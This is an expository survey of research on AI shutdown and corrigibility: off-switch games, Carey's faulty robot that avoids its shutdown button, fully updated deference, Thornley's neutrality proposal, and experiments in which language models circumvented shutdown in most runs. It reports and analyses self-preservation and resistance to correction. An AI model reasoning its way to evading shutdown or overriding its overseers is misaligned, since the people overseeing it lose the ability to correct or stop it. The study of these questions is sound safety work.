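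These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the human cares about. Suppose the delivery robot scores routes only on speed and smoothness. One of three routes is best on both, another is worst on both, and the third is exactly halfway between them. No weights make the middle route the single best choice, so if a nurse orders the robot to take it, the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes another route. But the nurse may have chosen the middle route because it passes a patient who needs checking. If the model had a third feature representing this, the robot could explain the order and follow it.

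In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of those features obeyed too little and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed too much but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore prefer a model with too many features over one with too few.

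Obedience also depends on how the robot infers the reward weights. A maximum-likelihood robot uses the weights that make the orders so far most probable and ignores its prior. If the weights are suitably bounded in size, it obeys the first order whenever any weights could justify that order. An error in the assumed noise level doesn't change its actions, though it can change those of the theoretically optimal robot.

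Milli and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood robot's early obedience to detect missing features. Their robot obeyed the first ten orders and calculated what fraction of them it would have followed if each had been the first it received. If that fraction was well below one, the robot concluded that its model was probably wrong and kept obeying. It did better than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

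### An error in the set of rewards

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered a programming mistake that the robot has no reason to suspect. The robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the formula into 2 + 52θ, so the faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

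The human can order the robot to shut down, for a reward of 0, after it has started the risky action. The faulty robot ignores the order. It is uncertain about θ, but the action looks better than shutting down under both values of θ, so nothing it could learn about θ from the order would change its decision. It also assumes that people choose at random in fewer than 1% of cases, and it takes the order for one of these. As in the case where the incentive to defer vanishes, the robot is sure that the action is good, but here it is wrong to be sure.

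A faulty robot with θ = 1 occurs 5% of the time and loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The human can never earn more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does. Carey compared this with a robot whose code forces it to obey a shutdown order. The human can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that starts the risky one. This earns 1 from each of the nine in ten robots that work and 0 from each faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

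However, a faulty robot that knows about the forced shutdown has a reason to avoid the situations in which the human can order it. If another route leads to the same result without passing the button, it takes that route, and the average is negative again. Carey tried two changes to the reward:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot stop, but working robots shut down too and accomplish nothing.
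- A payment equal to what the robot expected to earn by continuing is meant to make it indifferent to the button. In Carey's version, the robot keeps the button if avoiding it has a small cost, but avoids it if doing so brings even a small benefit, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

Carey also found an error that Milli and colleagues' test would miss. Suppose the robot's software treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same action, and always performs the bad one. The human keeps ordering the good action, and the robot predicts these orders perfectly, so it passes the test and concludes that its model is sound. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can pass the test and still never shut down.

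None of this contradicts the earlier theorems, which assume that the robot draws correct conclusions about the reward from what it observes. The rate of one faulty robot in ten is also an assumption, chosen to make the loss large. Carey objects that people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong, but the incentive to defer depends on the prior, the candidate rewards and the list of actions all being adequate. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove. The forced shutdown meets the first condition, but the robot that avoids the button shows that the second is hard to meet.

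### Learning from comparisons

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a belief about U without modelling how the robot learned it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models that learning. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends the other a message. Here the message is a list of the human's choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much the human likes every possible amount, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then proposes a new recipe and can impose it, drop it or let the human decide. Both players know the prior and how noisy the human's choices are.

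| | Robot certain of the human's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | deferring ties with the best alternative | deferring is best |
| Human sometimes errs | deferring is never best | depends on the errors and the uncertainty |

In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility never deferred. Three robots that approximated the full distribution in different ways deferred in some of the games, with fairly small differences between them. The simulation mostly illustrates the theorem, since a robot with a single estimate treats it as certain, but it is still relevant to RLHF with a single fixed reward model. Benavoli and colleagues warn against neural networks that produce only point predictions, a limitation that an ensemble can overcome.

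A penalty for asking weakens the incentive to defer. The robot with q = 0.95 gains only 0.5 by deferring to a perfect nurse, so it won't ask if the penalty is larger than that. A robot that is certain won't accept any penalty, even if the human never errs. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep control shouldn't penalise a robot for asking.

Some inconsistent choices aren't mistakes. Suppose a shop employee must either refund a customer immediately or first have the product sent back for inspection. The employee cares about the customer's goodwill and the shop's money, but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. If the software requires a choice, the employee may choose the refund on Monday and the inspection on Tuesday. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*,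 point out that a robot that assumes a single utility function will treat such reversals as errors. If the choices look like coin tosses, p is close to one half, and even a robot with q = 0.6 will decide for itself, overruling people on questions where their own values conflict.

The proposed remedy is to let people answer that they can't choose, and to estimate several utility functions instead of one. The robot then rejects an option only if another dominates it. When the human is rational, deferring is never dominated. This guarantee is weaker than before, because acting may not be dominated either, in which case the robot need not defer.

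The same paper proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the robot's task. An ordinary bonus for obeying, however large, fails whenever the task offers more. With absolute priority, the robot compares options by task reward only when they respect the instruction equally well. Such preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, so they can't be represented by giving each option a single number. Because the designers impose this priority directly, the robot's obedience no longer depends on its uncertainty about the task. But a robot that followed the rule strictly would give up any amount of task reward for the slightest increase in the chance of obeying, and it would still have to recognise what counts as a shutdown instruction.

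### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of the situation. It keeps the other favourable assumptions: the human is rational, the human and the agent share one reward, asking the human carries no penalty, and there is a single round.

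In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a reward of 0.

| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always defers, the human learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0, the average reward for running it is −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, the average is 2, so the human agrees. Always deferring therefore earns an average of 1 over all four cases.

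The players do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and so refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the highest possible. The best policy therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human in two of the four cases, and in one of them the human would have been right to refuse.

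Garber and colleagues proved that the robot can always defer without losing any reward if its observations add nothing to the human's. In the opposite case, where the human's observations add nothing to the robot's, the robot never needs to defer. One might expect deference to increase steadily between these extremes as the human learns more, but it doesn't. In a second version of the example, there are three equally likely operating systems and two types of code:

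| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the robot does best by always deferring. The human agrees only on version 2.0, and the average reward is 1. If the human sees the full number, always deferring would earn 7/6, but the robot can earn 4/3 by running type A without asking and deferring only for type B. This works because the human can then refuse type B only on version 1.0. Better information for the human increases the reward but makes the robot defer less. Garber and colleagues found that giving the robot less information can also make it defer less.

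Letting the robot explain itself solves the problem if it can report everything it has seen, because the human can then make every decision. Communication may not help if the robot can send only limited messages. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one possible message changes the best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. The effect also occurs with a human who ignores the fact that the robot asked, so it does not depend on people working out what a request implies. With such a human, extra information can even lower the reward.

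It is unknown how often real tasks have payoffs like these, and Garber and colleagues leave the question open. A robot could run the legacy code without asking and still have a working off switch, so the examples are better evidence about when a robot will ask for permission than about whether it will disable the switch. They matter most if the shared reward leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose the legacy code deletes a file the human wanted to keep, and the reward doesn't count that loss. The policy with the highest score would delete the file without asking.

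## Whether deference lasts once the agent has learned

In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the human because the human knows something it doesn't. Once the robot has learned what the human knows, that reason is gone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. Their argument has four premises:

1. The agent defers only while it expects the human's decision to be better informed than its own.
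2. Evidence about the human shrinks this advantage, and a capable agent can collect a lot of evidence.
3. The agent's candidate rewards, or its rule for updating their probabilities, may leave out something people want.
4. The agent can foresee that it will go on learning, and takes this into account when it decides whether to accept being switched off now.

If all four are true, the agent can stop deferring while its objective is still wrong, and it may start to resist long before it has finished learning.

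### How learning competes with the off switch

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that has three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI rules out blue paperclips and considers the other two theories equally likely. Suppose the right product is worth 100 and the wrong one 0, and people left to themselves would achieve 60 whichever of the two theories is true.

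| The AI's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Make one of the two products | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Accept being switched off | 60 |
| Stay on, find out which product is right at a cost of 5, then make it | 95 |

The AI would let people switch it off if it didn't have the last option, even though it thinks they are less efficient, but it resists when it has that option. Its calculation would be the same if people wanted neither product and just happened to like red.

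Stuart Russell replied that staying on to learn is an action, which the AI can announce and let the human veto. By the off-switch theorem, the AI should allow the veto unless it is already certain what the human will decide. If staying on is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees nothing to worry about. This reply works as long as the AI thinks staying on might be bad. But in the example, staying on is better by 35 under both theories. The AI is therefore sure that a person who reaches for the switch is making a mistake, so it has no reason to defer.

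An agent can start resisting even earlier when there are many tasks. In an example from *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a robot has 100 rounds and two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. Shutting down earns 0, so the robot does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the other action in the next one. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves this, because a rational human would then order a shutdown only if no action was worth waiting for. But people make mistakes when they judge long plans, and approving every small step takes a lot of their time.

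### Whether learning really ends deference

The second premise has good theoretical support. Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot's estimate of the reward converges on the truth, the robot eventually obeys only as often as the human's orders are optimal. In their simulations, obedience fell steadily towards this level. The loss was harmless there because the robot ended up ignoring only mistaken orders.

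Some ambiguity about rewards never goes away, however much behaviour the robot sees, but this usually isn't enough to preserve deference. The robot has a reason to defer only if the human's decisions depend on the true reward, since otherwise they are no better than random choices. When the decisions do depend on the true reward, the robot can usually learn from them.

Even a robot that understands people's values perfectly can have reason to defer to them, because they may know facts that it doesn't. For example, a nurse who has just moved a patient can usefully stop a delivery if the robot doesn't know about the move. This reason to defer lasts only as long as people know relevant facts that the robot doesn't.

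### Whether the objective is still wrong

If the true reward is among the candidates and the agent's inference is sound, the agent does no harm when it stops deferring. An agent that refuses to shut down is then right that people would be worse off if it did. Russell thinks the paperclip example is circular, since an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero.

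Yudkowsky argues that under every learning rule anyone knows how to write, the AI would eventually find further evidence not worth collecting, and would then maximise an average reward far from what people value. Nobody has proved this. Work on misspecified models supports the weaker claim that an agent can settle on a wrong reward even with unlimited data. A comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* gives the example of an AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it concludes that you are biased against admitting your plain tastes.

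Russell also argues that a small error would not matter. If maximising the learned reward gives people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, they are probably still far better off than without the AI. This is true, but Russell is measuring the error by its results. A reward formula can be almost correct and still lead to terrible results. In the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, an error of just over 1% trapped the agent in the worst state.

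Relying on a correct prior is also open to Carey's objection that people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that could safely act on its own judgement. But if its designers had left out a line of code, the AI would not let them add it.

Reward uncertainty could still serve as a stopgap. While an agent is unsure, its designers can correct it and examine what it has learned before giving it more power. The fourth premise limits how long this period lasts, because an agent that expects to learn can resist early, as the AI in the example does while it still considers paperclips and staples equally likely.

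### Leaving room for the unknown

A designer could give some probability to rewards that the AI can't describe. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.1% to "something I haven't thought of", in which case staying on is worse than shutting down by some amount L. It expects people to press the switch whenever this is true, and to press it by mistake 1% of the time otherwise. After a press, the probability rises to

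0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.09

Since staying on is otherwise better by 35, the AI accepts being switched off if L is more than about 350. So even a small doubt can preserve deference if the possible harm is large.

This works only if the AI also believes it couldn't discover the missing reward by staying on, since otherwise it would stay on and look. The doubt must also persist as the AI gains experience. If years of smooth operation reduce the probability from 0.1% to 0.001%, L has to be about 35,000. A designer could set a minimum probability, but the AI would then ignore some of its evidence.

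If the AI keeps its doubt, it will obey many mistaken presses of the switch. It estimates that about ten out of eleven presses are mistakes, and it gives up 35 each time it obeys one. If the same doubt applies to everything the AI does, it may refuse to try anything new, like the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter. Carey adds that reliable deference would require uncertainty about everything that could matter, and that nobody can compute with all possible worlds and all possible values. Any practical approximation could leave out whatever makes people want to press the switch.

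### The update rule as the real goal

Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* describes an agent that values eating cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and at €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. The agent has a reason to study history, and might defer to a historian until it has read the archives. But its designers have already fixed how much it values cake in each case, so if cake should be worth nothing, the agent can't learn this from history.

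An agent with a definite prior and update rule maximises one fixed objective, however unsure it is about the reward. The AI researcher Richard Ngo concludes that specifying an update rule that leads to a good goal is just another form of the problem of specifying a good goal, and that the uncertainty is a distraction.

Russell argues that moving a problem up a level can be real progress. Guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number is hopeless, for example, but people can write an algorithm that finds it. Yudkowsky partly agrees, because a rule that could learn human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than a full list of them. But a learned reward has no check comparable to squaring a square root, because opposite rewards can explain the same behaviour if the assumed planners differ too.

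Ngo is therefore right that the update rule specifies the goal. But calling the uncertainty a distraction is an exaggeration, because it leads the agent to ask questions while it learns, which an agent that was already certain would not do. The uncertainty still can't correct errors in the update rule that is supposed to resolve it.

### Deference as a preference

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, contrasts deference that arises from reward uncertainty with deference that the agent has learned as a preference in its own right. In his example, a robot must deliver an item and thinks there is a 60% chance the customer wants it at home and a 40% chance they want it at the office. The customer is having lunch at a restaurant on one of the routes. Delivering to the right place is worth 1.

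A badly designed robot adopts the most probable reward, so it counts only a home delivery as a success. If it meets the customer at the restaurant, there is a 40% chance that it will learn the delivery should go to the office and take it there, which its current reward counts as a failure. It therefore takes a detour to avoid the restaurant. A robot that considers both possible rewards expects 0.6 if it doesn't meet the customer and 1 if it does, so it goes to the restaurant. But once it is sure of the address, meeting the customer no longer increases its expected reward.

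The robot could instead learn that customers don't want robots to avoid them. It would then stay where the customer can correct it even when it is certain of the address. Learning this preference is a narrower task than learning everything the customer values, and most people would give the same answer if asked about it. Christiano thinks both approaches could stop the robot from avoiding the customer, but he doubts that reward uncertainty addresses the main problems of alignment.

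A learned preference for deference doesn't disappear as the robot learns about other things. However, training could produce a poor substitute for that preference, as it did for the goal of getting the coin in CoinRun. A robot that has learned to drive past restaurants would pass the same tests as one that wants customers to be able to correct it.

### Agents that don't compare longer and shorter lives

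The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a design that doesn't rely on uncertainty about the reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the design and the 2024 theorem behind it. Under the theorem's six assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if its shutdown button stays unpressed will prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself.

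Thornley's solution is an agent that prefers one course of events to another only if both last equally long. For example, a coin-collecting robot that will shut down after two steps unless it presses a button for three more would have no preference between pressing the button and shutting down after two steps.

| Option | Length of life | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 steps | 1 |
| A+ | 2 steps | 2 |
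| B | 5 steps | 3 |

The robot prefers A+ to A, but it has no preference between A and B, or between A+ and B. Similarly, a small improvement to one of two incomparable careers doesn't settle the choice between them. In the robot's case, no number of extra coins will make it favour either the shorter life or the longer one.

The robot chooses at random between A+ and B, so it still extends its life half the time if pressing the button is free. But suppose it had to spend a coin to stop people from shutting it down. Whether its life then lasted two steps or five, it would have one coin fewer than it could have had in a life of that length. If it reasons separately about each length, it has no reason to spend the coin. This doesn't depend on what the robot knows about people's wishes, so learning about them gives it no new reason to resist.

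Carissa Cullen and others (2026), whose work Thorstad discusses, trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent divides its choices between lengths of life, and usefulness by

Σ P(l) · (coins collected in a life of length l) / (most coins possible in that length)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

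Thorstad objects that this design sacrifices too much performance. In the example, the neutral robot collects 2.5 coins on average, while an ordinary robot always chooses B and collects 3. If the longer life offered 100 coins, the neutral robot would average 51 and the ordinary one 100, but the neutral robot would still get a perfect score for usefulness. Thorstad compares the neutral robot to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying tax whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

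The comparison is fair, but ignoring this connection also removes the robot's motive to resist. The owners can extend the robot's life themselves if they want more coins. The drawback is harder to avoid on long projects where the robot has to keep itself running without supervision.

### Giving shutdown priority over the task

Benavoli and colleagues argue that safe agents need uncertainty, incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities, in which some things matter infinitely more than others. The incomplete preferences belong to the human, whose values may conflict, and do not depend on how long the agent runs.

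If preferences about shutting down are independent of preferences about the task, the robot's utility is the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. Benavoli and colleagues proved that the shutdown term must depend on the human's current instruction. If the term were fixed, the robot would shut itself down without being asked when the reward favored being off, or resist shutdown when it favored being on. Learning this term from people's choices is risky, because if the data don't record the instruction, the robot learns to prefer whichever option people chose most often.

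Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction absolute priority instead of adding a bonus for obeying. Four tasks worth 30 each would outweigh a bonus of 100. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option infinitely good, so the robot couldn't tell a useful task from a useless one.

However, their model takes the instruction as given. If a robot could dissuade a nurse from ordering a shutdown, it would be fully obedient whether or not it succeeded, so the value of the task could give it a reason to try. Carey's robot exploited a similar gap by taking a route around its shutdown button.

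*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses this kind of avoidance for updates to an agent's goal. The agent can reject any update without penalty, so it gains nothing by preventing people from proposing one. The method gives the agent a new reward, which values each action by the return expected under the original goal if the agent rejected updates. The agent acts as it would have before, but accepts the updates. The method doesn't require uncertainty about the goal, but it depends on predicting what would happen if the agent rejected updates, which it never does.

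### Whether the shutdown theorems justify pessimism

Thorstad's main conclusion is that, unless someone defends several further assumptions, such theorems don't show that it is hard to build a competent agent that will shut down on request before it causes a catastrophe.

Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request can change the agent's decision by providing evidence of danger. Suppose staying on is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to a catastrophe, while shutting down is worth 0. If a request raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 5%, the expected value of staying on falls from about 9 to about −40. A request can also change the decision because the agent may care about respecting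 people's wishes. If it does, it isn't indifferent to interfering with the button after a request, contrary to what the theorem assumes.

The first effect is the same as in the off-switch game, and it disappears if the agent is sure it already knows the danger. The second can last only if training has given the agent a concern for people's wishes, which is close to Christiano's deference as a preference. Thorstad's argument shows that the theorem allows for agents that shut down on request, but it gives no method for producing one.

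In a 2023 theorem about goals learned in training, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led it to act optimally in the situations it met. The agent then reaches a new situation where it can either shut down or go to states that it can keep revisiting. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping the reward of the "off" state with that of any of those states gives an equally likely function that favours staying on, provided that later rewards count for nearly as much as immediate ones. With nine such states, the chance that the agent will choose to shut down is at most about one in ten.

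Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because trained networks apply what they have learned to similar cases. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues, against earlier work by Alex Turner and others, that knowing how an agent would act under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about how it will act. Brown and Young's maze experiments also count against equal likelihood, since their agents' preferences between new objects followed regular patterns. But the CoinRun agents showed that regular patterns aren't always the intended ones, and such patterns could favour staying on as easily as shutting down.

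Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

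Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when told exactly how to shut themselves down. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions rather than a preference for staying on. All of this evidence comes from older models doing a harmless task, where shutting down only left some maths problems unsolved.
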